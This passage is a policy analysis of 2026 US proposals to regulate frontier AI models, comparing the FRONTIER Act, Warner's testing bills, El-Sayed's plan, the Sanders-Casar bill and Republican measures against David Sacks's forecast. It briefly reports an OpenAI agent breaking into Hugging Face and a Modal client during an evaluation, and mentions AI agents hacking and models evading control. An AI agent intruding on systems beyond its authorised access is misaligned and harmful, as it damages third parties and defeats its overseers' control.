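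Schumer's record is a better guide than his relatives. In January 2022, when Democrats last controlled both Congress and the White House and Schumer was Senate majority leader, the Senate Judiciary Committee voted 16 to 6 for a bill to stop the largest technology platforms from favouring their own products. Schumer never brought it to a vote of the full Senate. In 2023 he made AI a personal cause and held nine closed-door forums with executives, researchers and advocates. The following May he and three colleagues published a road map for legislation, but no broad AI law followed. An observer in 2023 could have been very confident that a major push was under way but would have struggled to identify a specific bill.

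The platform bill is part of Congress's longer failure to regulate social media, which Newton takes as his main warning. After the 2016 election, members of both parties were angry at social media companies, and Congress repeatedly summoned their executives but never passed meaningful regulation. The Kids Online Safety Act came closest. It passed the Senate 91 to 3 in July 2024 but died in the House without a vote. Judges and juries ended up doing most of the regulating. Newton blames Congress's failure partly on the lack of an agreed goal, and he sees the same problem now because no one agrees on what "safe" AI means.

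Congress may do more this time because some leading AI developers are asking for new rules, whereas social media companies mostly resisted them. California and New York also already have legislation that could serve as a model, and a serious accident could suddenly make the subject a higher priority. Shakeel Hashim of the AI newsletter Transformer went much further than Sacks did on the podcast, predicting that a bill to regulate frontier models would pass in the first months of 2027 and that Trump might sign it. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that the probability of legislation was "much higher than people anticipate".

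### What would count as a major push

A bill from an individual member is too easy a test of Sacks's "100%", because Trahan will probably introduce one within weeks of the new Congress. Hearings are almost as certain, but they count as oversight, not legislation.

A committee vote is a more serious standard. Several relevant committees will have chairs who want to act and two years to do it. The chance that at least one approves a substantial bill on AI companies or their models looks like 95% or better. Most of the remaining doubt comes from events that could crowd out other legislation, such as a financial crisis or a wider war.

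The backing of party leaders is harder to get. One early sign of it will be how the bills are numbered, since the House reserves H.R. 1 to H.R. 10 for the speaker to assign, usually to the majority's priorities. If an AI bill gets one of those numbers, or if Jeffries schedules a floor vote on an AI bill, Sacks will clearly have been right about the push. A House floor vote on some AI bill is very likely, given the size of the majority and the popularity of the cause. The chance of a floor vote on a bill about frontier models, the kind that worries Sacks, is perhaps three in four. The odds are lower still in the Senate, because floor time is scarcer and Schumer has let a technology bill die there before.

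Trahan's bills, Casar's call for testimony and Schumer's priority were all public before 7 November. Technology shares had fallen sharply on 5 November, partly because investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI development, although they also doubted that the industry's huge spending would pay off. On the loose definition, then, Sacks was close to describing what was already happening. But the Democrats had not announced a bill on frontier models backed by their leaders, and "100%" was too high a probability for that.

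## What would the Democrats' bills and plans require?

On 23 September 2026, six weeks before the podcast, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar unveiled a bill containing most of what Sacks predicted. The bill would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence and require developers of the most advanced systems to get federal approval before releasing them. It is unclear whether the rest of the party will support these measures, because the other Democratic proposals are either milder or too vague to judge.

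Any of these bills that the current Congress doesn't pass will expire when the new one convenes in January. Their sponsors will have to reintroduce them and will probably change them, since they wrote the current versions for a Republican Congress. The current texts are still better evidence of what Democrats want than anything Democrats said on election night.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed bill has sponsors from both parties. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats, including Scott Peters, supported it. The draft covered frontier models, the workforce, cybersecurity and research. According to the section-by-section summary from Trahan's office, it would also have made the Commerce Department's AI centre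 permanent in law and tasked it with writing voluntary standards.

The draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, an idea that had already brought Trahan "significant pushback", as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. The House Democratic Commission on AI, which Jeffries had set up, publicly opposed the draft within hours, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). So Trahan was not speaking for her party when she asked for less regulation than Sacks now expects.

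On 23 July the same six members introduced the frontier part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, which Frank Pallone and Zoe Lofgren hope to chair in January. Peters said in a statement released by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that he had supported the earlier draft "so we could develop a better bill".

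Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a company's duties grow with its size. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's, is a frontier developer. When it releases a new model, it must publish a model card, a report that describes the model's intended uses, any restrictions on them and the results of tests for catastrophic risk. The company can publish the card on the day of release, so it causes no delay. The company must also tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of learning of a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control. If someone's life is in imminent danger, it has 24 hours to tell law enforcement.

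A developer counts as large if, over three years, it has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Large developers would also have to publish a safety plan, follow it, and pay an outside auditor to check each year that they did. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to hire a private organisation licensed by the Commerce Department to check whether the plan is good enough.

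These thresholds address much of Sacks's complaint that AI rules would spread to most of Silicon Valley. The Commerce Department could raise them but not lower them. But a developer has to meet both the revenue and the spending test, so a research lab that spends $5 billion on a powerful model and sells nothing would not need a safety plan or an auditor.

The licensed organisation has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Taken literally, this standard is lenient. Suppose a model is expected to produce $100 billion in benefits and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people. Federal agencies usually value preventing a death at about $13 million, so the expected loss is 0.001 × 1,000,000 × $13 million, or $13 billion, and the model would easily pass.

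If the organisation finds a problem, it recommends corrections, and the developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about them. This part of the bill is most like the notes in Sacks's forecast. But the recommendations come from a private body and concern only catastrophic risk, and the developer can sell the model while the two sides disagree.

The bill bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file at the Commerce Department. This looks like a licence, but the statement only lists the company's name, offices, main owners and some contacts, and the bill gives the department no grounds for rejecting it because of what a model can do.

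### The emergency power

The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary can start with a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days and needs no hearing if the danger seems too close to wait for one. A final order needs written reasons and lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it after making new findings. The developer can challenge a final order in federal court, but it can't challenge a provisional order there until a final one follows, unless it argues that the law itself is unconstitutional.

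A bill that a Republican introduced would therefore let an official stop a release on the day the developer wanted it. This is still very different from requiring approval for every model, because developers can release a model unless the secretary acts.

How narrow the power is depends on two definitions. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of a few ways:

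- The model gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that isn't publicly available.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

A chatbot that repeats a false claim about vaccines does none of these things, no matter how many people believe the claim. The bill also excludes information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form. It mentions only two kinds of deception by a model, theft by false pretences and tricking the model's developer to get around safety controls.

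The second definition is looser. It covers a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk is itself only a risk of disaster. A secretary could argue that the risk is present as soon as the model exists, even if the disaster is years away. A court might reject that reading, but if it stood, the secretary could use the emergency power against any model that is very good at biology, though not against political speech.

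The bill also makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would stop officials from avoiding the deadlines by imposing such a restriction informally. The clause does not cover pressure on other grounds, so it would not prevent the calls about disinformation that worry Sacks.

### Fines and state laws

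Most violations of the FRONTIER Act carry fines of up to $1 million a day. For a company with Anthropic's annualized revenue of about $65 billion, this is around 0.6% of its daily revenue, so the fine alone would do little to deter it. Defying an emergency order carries fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill would also preempt some state laws, though not as many as the June draft. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers about disclosure, outside audits or incident reports related to catastrophic risk. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. The bill would probably block these existing laws too, despite the word "new", because it bars states from enforcing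 such rules as well as adopting them. The preemption has no end date, whereas the draft's would have lasted three years.

States would keep their general laws, their rules on how businesses use AI, and their laws protecting children. Their attorneys general could sign up to receive the federal incident reports and sue developers that break the federal rules. Under the bill, a developer in California would take on new duties, such as the outside audits, in exchange for a single set of rules.

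### Warner's two bills

Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, has proposed testing models before release. His first proposal, in July, was a Senate bill called the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs much of America's electronic spying and cyber defence, access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release.

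The bill defines a frontier model as any model that performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, economic security, or public health or safety, with no compute threshold. A new board of officials and outside experts would work out how to test for this. The law could therefore cover a small company that trained a cheap but dangerous model. A large company might not know whether a new model was covered until it had tested it.

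After testing the model, the NSA sends the developer guidance, which the bill calls voluntary. A developer that gave access on time can release the model on the planned day, whatever the NSA found. A developer that didn't give access on time has seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over, or it faces a fine of at least $100,000 a day.

The fine runs for every day the model is on the market without the NSA's guidance, so a developer that missed the deadline could, oddly, keep paying until it receives advice it is free to ignore. The law firm King & Spalding, in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, calls the system "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime", which seems right.

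In September Warner pushed a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. It would put a safety board in the Commerce Department and give the board access to models 45 days before release. Developers would have to report incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours in some cases.

The board probably could not block a release. It would have 45 days of access in which to find problems and warn the company, but neither the access rule nor the reporting rule gives it a veto. A veto would also be a big departure from the July bill, in which Warner deliberately made the NSA's advice voluntary. The 45-day wait would still be a burden, though. It is more than twice as long as in July and half as long as the 90-day review that Sacks helped weaken.

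Warner asked the Senate on 29 September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican, objected, according to Warner's office. Two days later, Warner promised to keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Cruz's objection reveals little about the bill's support, because no other senator had to take a position. It also doesn't show that Republicans reject government checks on AI, since senators of both parties had been discussing whether to let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

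### El-Sayed's agency

Abdul El-Sayed published his second AI plan of the campaign, Abdul for U.S. Senate's *AI Under Control* (2026), three weeks before Michigan elected him to the Senate. He reportedly wants a cabinet-level agency that could block the release of dangerous models and order developers to shut down models already in use. The plan would also ban dangerous models and protect whistleblowers, according to Common Dreams' *El-Sayed Releases Policy Proposal to Get AI Development 'Under Control'* (2026).

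The plan opens with a list of recent security failures, above all a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. According to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), OpenAI said five days later that one of its own AI agents was responsible, and that the company had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the evaluation in which the break-in occurred. The agent had also compromised a client of Modal, another technology company.

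This is a good argument for regulating AI companies, but not for pre-release approval. The agent did its damage during a test, so a check at release would have come too late. Rules on how companies run models internally would address this problem better. The FRONTIER Act has some of these rules, including one that calls for a summary every three months of the risks from internal use.

A power to block releases differs from an approval requirement in what happens when the agency does nothing. An understaffed agency would hold up every release if its approval were required, but very few if it only had the power to block them. El-Sayed will have to choose between the two when he turns his plan into a bill, and define which models count as dangerous.

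### The Sanders and Casar bill

Sanders and Casar's bill would require federal approval before anyone could deploy an advanced AI system. It would create a new department, which Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, describes as cabinet-level. On that point, the bill matches Sacks's prediction exactly.

The bill goes further than Sacks predicted in other ways. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that it would stop development of the most advanced systems until the department had written safety rules. Federal agencies often take more than a year to write major rules, and this department would first have to hire staff. The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

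Cappelletti reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first criterion would be hard to apply, because AI models already do better than people at some mental tasks and worse at others. The second is closer to what worries the sponsors, but testers would need a safe way to find out whether a model had that ability.

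Several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. They were speaking for themselves and not for their employers, but their support makes it harder to dismiss the bill as the work of people who don't understand the technology. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in the Republican Congress, and the new majority won't necessarily improve its chances much, because a Democratic leader who wants a law on frontier AI doesn't need to start with a ban and a pause.

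Besides proposing this bill and the public equity stakes that Sacks attacked, Sanders joined Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York in calling for a moratorium on data centres. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) cites Warner's response to the moratorium proposal as an example of divisions among Democrats.

### Liability and data centres

Some of the Democrats' plans rely on liability and would not involve reviewing models. Trahan's office has promised a liability bill, and Warner has a narrower one. His SAFE AI Act would let victims sue when someone uses their likeness to generate child sexual abuse material, according to a July announcement from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026). Sacks himself prefers liability, so a Democratic bill that relied on it would not fit his forecast well.

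Warner wants federal minimum standards for data centres and a fund for workers who lose their jobs to AI, as Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner unveils AI legislative package*. His plans also include disclosure of data centres' energy and water use, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). The data centre rules could make training a model more expensive, or delay it if a data centre opens late, but they would not give anyone influence over the model's answers to users.

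### One model under three regimes

To compare the measures, suppose each became law on 1 March 2027 and a company plans to release a model called Heron on 1 June 2029. The company trained Heron with 4 × 10^26 operations. Over the previous three years it earned $12 billion and spent $20 billion on AI, so it counts as a very large developer. On 20 May, testers find that Heron gives dangerous help with engineering a virus.

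Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would have published its safety plan by 1 March 2028. By 2029 it would probably also have a licensed organisation checking its work. If that organisation made the discovery and judged the risk imminent, it would have until 23 May to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce. If the secretary did nothing, the company could publish its model card and release Heron on 1 June.

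If the secretary instead served a provisional order on 25 May, Heron would miss its release date. The company would have until 4 June to ask for a hearing, and if it asked on the last day, the secretary would have to rule by 4 July. The provisional order would lapse on 9 July unless a final order replaced it. A final order issued on 6 July would run until 4 October, and the secretary could then renew it for up to 90 days at a time. If the company fixed the problem in August, the secretary would have to lift the order.

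Warner's September bill would require the company to give the board access to Heron by 17 April. The board could report the virus problem on 20 May and urge the company to wait. But if the board has no veto, the company could still go ahead on 1 June. It would be taking a big legal risk, since plaintiffs could use the board's warning as evidence in any lawsuit. If an incident followed on 10 June, the company would have to report it by 13 June under the 72-hour deadline, or by 10 July under the 30-day one.

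El-Sayed's agency could forbid the release on 20 May, or order the company to shut Heron down after it came out. The plan has no statutory deadlines yet, so the company could not know when the agency would decide. If the agency took 90 days, the company would have to submit Heron by 3 March. If the company made a fix in late May and the 90 days started again, the release would slip to late August.

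### The measures compared

The table adds Warner's July bill and the Sanders and Casar bill to the three regimes above.

| Measure | Covered models | Reviewer | Power to block release | Permitted grounds | Penalties | Effect on state laws | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations; extra duties for large developers | Private auditors and licensed organisations; Commerce Department | Emergency orders only | Imminent catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million a day; up to $10 million a day and 10 years in prison for defying an emergency order | Preempts rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk | In House committees since 23 July |
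| Warner's July bill | Very capable at tasks that pose serious risks to security, public health or safety | NSA | No | None; guidance is voluntary | At least $100,000 a day | No preemption in its testing rules | Introduced 21 July |
| Warner's September bill | Frontier models | Commerce Department board | Probably not; 45-day wait | None apparent | Unclear | Unclear | Blocked in the Senate on 29 September |
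| El-Sayed's plan | Dangerous models, not yet defined | New cabinet-level agency | Yes, and shutdowns | Danger, not yet defined | Not yet drafted | Not yet drafted | Campaign plan |
| Sanders and Casar bill | Advanced systems; superintelligence banned | New Department of AI | Yes; approval required | Safety rules that the department would write | Up to 20 years in prison in some cases | Unclear | Unveiled 23 September |

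### How close do they come to Sacks's road map?

The Sanders and Casar bill includes the department and the mandatory review that Sacks predicted, and any approval process would produce notes of some kind. El-Sayed's plan comes fairly close to what Sacks described. Warner's bills would require a review, but the reviewers' notes would apparently be advisory. The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary for AI security inside the Commerce Department and leave most of the reviewing to private organisations.

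His worry about disinformation has less support. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the testing rules in Warner's July bill list disinformation or political viewpoint as a ground for review. Sanders and El-Sayed emphasise the dangers of losing human control and of security breaches, which are also unrelated to political opinions.

Sacks could point to the words "public health" in Warner's July bill. An official might argue that writing persuasive falsehoods about vaccines poses a serious risk to public health, and that a model good at this task is therefore a frontier model. That would bring the model under the testing rule, but the guidance that follows concerns threats to the model's own security and its use by foreign actors for hacking, weapons or surveillance, and the developer could ignore that guidance.

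A law that lets a new agency decide its own grounds for acting poses a broader risk. "Safety" can mean protection from engineered viruses, but companies also use the word for their rules on hate speech and medical misinformation. If the Sanders department could define safety, a future secretary might stretch the term to cover what a model says about an election. A definition like the FRONTIER Act's would prevent much of this, at least on paper.

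Democrats have proposed some rules about AI content in other bills. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, from Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and Representative Julie Johnson of Texas, would ban distributing materially deceptive AI-generated audio or video about federal candidates if the aim is to influence an election or raise money. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* lists it alongside the AI Civil Rights Act, which deals with discrimination by algorithms and is therefore open to the objection Sacks made to Colorado's law. The Klobuchar bill would regulate disinformation by restricting the people who spread the fake audio or video, and would not give officials a say in a model's release.

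Warner's SAFE AI Act comes closer to combining content rules with model review. It would create a government-led process to test whether models can generate child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual intimate images, and federal agencies could not buy models that can. Both kinds of content are far from political opinion, and child sexual abuse material is already illegal. Still, the bill shows that Democrats are willing to have the government test models for what they produce as well as for how dangerous they are. Someone who distrusts regulators could reasonably ask what other content they would later test for.

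After the election, Trahan promised independent evaluation and liability, which is the best clue to what Democrats will try first. The FRONTIER Act already includes independent evaluation. With a Democratic majority, Trahan has less need to offer Republicans preemption, which her own party disliked, so a new version could drop it and add liability. There is perhaps a one-in-five chance that the Democrats' main frontier bill in 2027 will require approval before every release. The bill is more likely than not to include some power to stop a dangerous model, since Obernolte, a Republican, has already backed such a power.

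## Do Republicans also want AI models checked before release?

On 6 May 2026, six months before Sacks warned of a Democratic approval system, Kevin Hassett, the director of Trump's National Economic Council, suggested something very similar. He said that AI models that could create security vulnerabilities should be "released to the wild after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reports that he was describing an executive order under study.

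That order came out much weaker, and no Republican bill on frontier models became law. But several Republicans argued in 2026 for government checks on those models, and some wanted the checks to be mandatory.

### The White House's review plan

The plan followed fears that hackers could use models like Anthropic's Mythos to break into business and government networks. Anthropic had itself limited Mythos to selected partners, such as big technology companies and banks.

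On 4 May the New York Times reported that the administration was considering a government review process for new models. Officials had already described some of their plans to executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026). The White House was also discussing a framework in which the Pentagon would lead safety tests of AI for use by federal, state and local governments. Work on this framework began before Mythos came out, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), so Mythos was not the only reason for the interest in testing.

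The administration backed away from a compulsory review within weeks, so the 90-day review that Sacks fought was already optional. By 20 May, the draft order asked developers to submit certain models voluntarily up to 90 days before release, according to E&E News' *Trump’s big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*.

Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May, and the White House had invited top AI executives (Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). He postponed the signing because he disliked "certain aspects" of the text. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

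Some in the industry wanted to cut the 90 days to 14, but the order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) found only one other notable change, a consulting role for the commerce secretary.

The final text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up the system. The NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it next. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, and the public may wait much longer.

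Developers can decline all of this, and the order says that it does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so they would not cover a model that is poor at hacking but excellent at designing biological viruses.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the order, according to Fortune (2026). Their praise is little evidence that the order will work, because companies can refuse the review and so give up almost nothing by welcoming it.

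Sacks therefore knew first-hand that a Republican White House had wanted to review models before release. He could fairly reply that the White House quickly dropped the compulsory version. If the reports about the phone calls are right, a few objections from him and the industry were enough to shorten even the voluntary version.

### Hawley's testing bill and Kennedy's kill switch

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wants mandatory testing. His bill with Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would have the Energy Department test advanced AI and evaluate risks such as loss of control, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). They introduced it in September 2025, months before the alarm over Mythos.

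Developers would have to take part in the testing and give the department whatever it needed for the tests, which could include a model's code and weights. A developer that refused could not legally release the model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Under the bill, the department would also give Congress options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation, which Sacks has warned against.

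This is still different from pre-release approval, because the department would not have to find a model safe before its release. A developer that cooperated could release a model that had done badly in the tests. However, a developer would be breaking the rules until it supplied what the department asked for, so an official could delay a release by continuing to ask for more.

Hawley said the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted "to put a little more process around it". In September 2026, he and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote. In their letter, they cited recent hacking by groups of AI agents and argued that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

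John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a much smaller step. His bill would require developers to build a "kill switch", a mechanism for shutting down an AI system, and would leave the companies in control of it. In September he planned to ask the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably also in the session after them.

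Kennedy's bill would not require models to be checked before release. A kill switch can limit damage after something goes wrong, if the company notices in time and the model is still running on computers the company controls. It would do little about a stolen copy or an open model that thousands of people have downloaded.

In the House, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, went further than Kennedy. His bill with the Democrat Ted Lieu would let developers release what they liked, but it would require a kill switch in powerful frontier models and let the Department of Homeland Security order them shut down later. A company with millions of paying customers might fear that power more than a review before launch.

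### The talks between Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar

John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, were the Republicans with the most power to pass a bill. In 2026 they negotiated over frontier AI with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Thune had worked on AI legislation for years. Asked about frontier models in September, he said, "Guardrails there make sense to me," though he also wanted a "light touch" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026), in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*).

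The negotiators were considering a duty of care, which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could ask a company to prove that it is taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. In return for these federal rules, the bill would override state AI laws.

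That blocking power goes well beyond the voluntary review in Trump's order. But the accounts of it come from Senate aides and others close to the talks, and the senators had not published a text. Cruz and Thune may have been willing to discuss the power but not to vote for it. Cruz, who later blocked Warner's testing bill, described a narrower aim of dealing with catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats.

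Stan reports that the senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests and how much power the government should have. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models, while Republicans emphasised the industry's role. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was outside the talks but made an agreement harder because she opposed a light-touch law and did not want a weak federal standard to displace state laws. Gold (2026) nevertheless considered the bill the most likely route to legislation in 2026, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*.

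Time was also short. Cruz had cancelled a committee vote planned for the summer to concentrate on child safety, and by mid-September Congress was about to leave for the campaign. On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar acknowledged that the talks had stalled. "I'm frustrated by that," Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. He added that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

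That session is now under way, and there is no public sign of an agreement. The two Republicans have some reason to hurry, because they lose their majority in January and will then be much less likely to get preemption. Democrats have an incentive to wait, because in a few weeks they can write the first draft themselves.

### The White House Accord

On the day the Senate talks stalled, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as signatories. Other accounts name SpaceX, which xAI is part of, instead of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list.

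The companies promised internal safety controls, an internal team to monitor them, outside audits and board oversight. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed to some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the dates:

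| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check that it is complying |

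These steps could improve safety, but they don't amount to a check before release. The companies have to hire auditors by the end of December, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and release a new model the next week, before the auditor had examined anything. The companies also write their own minimum standards, so a thorough audit against them could still miss a danger they leave out.

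A company that misses a deadline breaks no law. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". The main risk for the company is displeasing an administration that can harm it in other ways. In October the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission can also sue companies that deceive consumers, and it might have a case against one that advertised an audit it never ordered.

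The White House was considering whether to make the accord legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If it did, the government would enforce outside audits of frontier models, which are also a central part of the FRONTIER Act.

### The Republican case against compulsory checks

Many Republicans don't want these checks to become compulsory, most often because of China. Mike Johnson, the House speaker, said a moratorium on AI development would make America lose its edge. He thought companies worried about safety could slow down voluntarily: "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." Sacks gave Anthropic and OpenAI similar advice.

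A moratorium is easier to argue against than a review, but a long review would also shrink the American lead over China. If American developers are six months ahead of their Chinese rivals, a 90-day wait before each release would cut their lead in publicly available models by half, and a 30-day wait would cut it by a sixth. The loss would not grow with every model, because a developer can build the next one while the government tests the last. The developer could also keep using the waiting model for its own research. The China argument is therefore fairly strong against a 90-day review of every model and much weaker against a short one.

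Distrust of federal agencies is another reason. An official who approves a model that later causes a disaster will get the blame, but hardly anyone will notice the useful products that a cautious official delays. Economists have long made this criticism of drug approval, and there is no obvious reason an AI regulator would be different. The criticism applies mainly to officials who can block a release. A testing body without that power would face less blame, though it may still ask for more time than it needs.

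Like some Republicans, Democratic Representative Lori Trahan distrusts some of the possible testers. She wants the testing to stay in the Commerce Department, in public view, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus". Under Trump's order, the NSA sets a classified threshold, so outsiders can't judge whether it is sensible.

Supporters of voluntary commitments argue that the industry understands the technology better than Congress does. Johnson, who has said he has never used a chatbot, pointed out that lawmakers "are not in the frontier labs". Thom Tillis, the retiring North Carolina senator, wanted companies to work out their own rules first. Congress could then write some of them into law, with consequences for companies that broke them. This would avoid locking a bad test into law. But until Congress acted, the most careless developer, whose models most need checking,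 could ignore the rules.

A Republican can want preemption and still accept federal testing. In the Senate talks, preemption was one of the conditions for a federal law. A company might well prefer satisfying one federal tester to satisfying several states. Democrats who like California's law have little reason to give it up unless the federal rule is at least as strong, and Cantwell objected on this point.

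Trump's position in September doesn't fit any of these arguments well. He called the fear of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also claimed that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. That is an argument against new laws, but it would leave the president with a great deal of power over AI.

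### Where the dividing line lies

The measures that Republicans supported in 2026 differ from one another at least as much as they differ from some Democratic bills:

| Measure | Main Republican backers | Check before release | Compulsory? | Can the government stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Trump | Government access for up to 30 days before release to partners | No | No |
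| White House Accord | Trump | Outside audits, with no link to release dates | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte | Private review of the largest developers' safety plans | Yes | In an emergency |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Hawley | Energy Department testing | Yes | Only if the developer does not comply |
| Senate draft | Cruz and Thune | Disputed | Yes | Yes, under the reported terms |
| Kennedy's bill | Kennedy | None | Yes, for the kill switch | No |
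| Lieu-Moran bill | Moran | None | Yes, for the kill switch | It can order shutdowns |

Sacks is wrong to describe testing AI models before release as a Democratic project. Trump's own order provides for it, and Hawley would require it. Warner's July bill would make the NSA's tests compulsory but let developers choose whether to follow its advice. The bill would be milder on developers in one respect than the draft Cruz and Thune were discussing.

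The parties are further apart on whether checks should be compulsory, although Republicans are themselves divided. Hawley, Obernolte and, with conditions, Thune support compulsory checks, while Trump and Johnson oppose them. The opponents had more influence in 2026. Republicans controlled both chambers all year and didn't bring a frontier AI bill to a vote in either. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said in September that he did not see a solution that was going to get a vote. On the same day, several senators said that their party had not discussed AI regulation in depth at its policy lunch.

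Sacks has a better case on government approval. The Sanders and Casar bill would require the government's permission before any advanced model is released, and none of the Republican measures would. Hassett came closest when he compared AI models to drugs, but the White House abandoned that comparison within weeks. Most Democrats have not endorsed a permission requirement either, so the divide is between the party's left and nearly everyone else in Congress. Some members of both parties support compulsory testing with a power to block a model in an emergency.

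## Could a power to approve AI models be used to censor speech?

Sanders and Casar want the government to approve AI models because some models could be dangerous. Sacks expects officials to use such a power on opinions as well. He hasn't set out every step between the two, but his remarks amount to roughly this argument:

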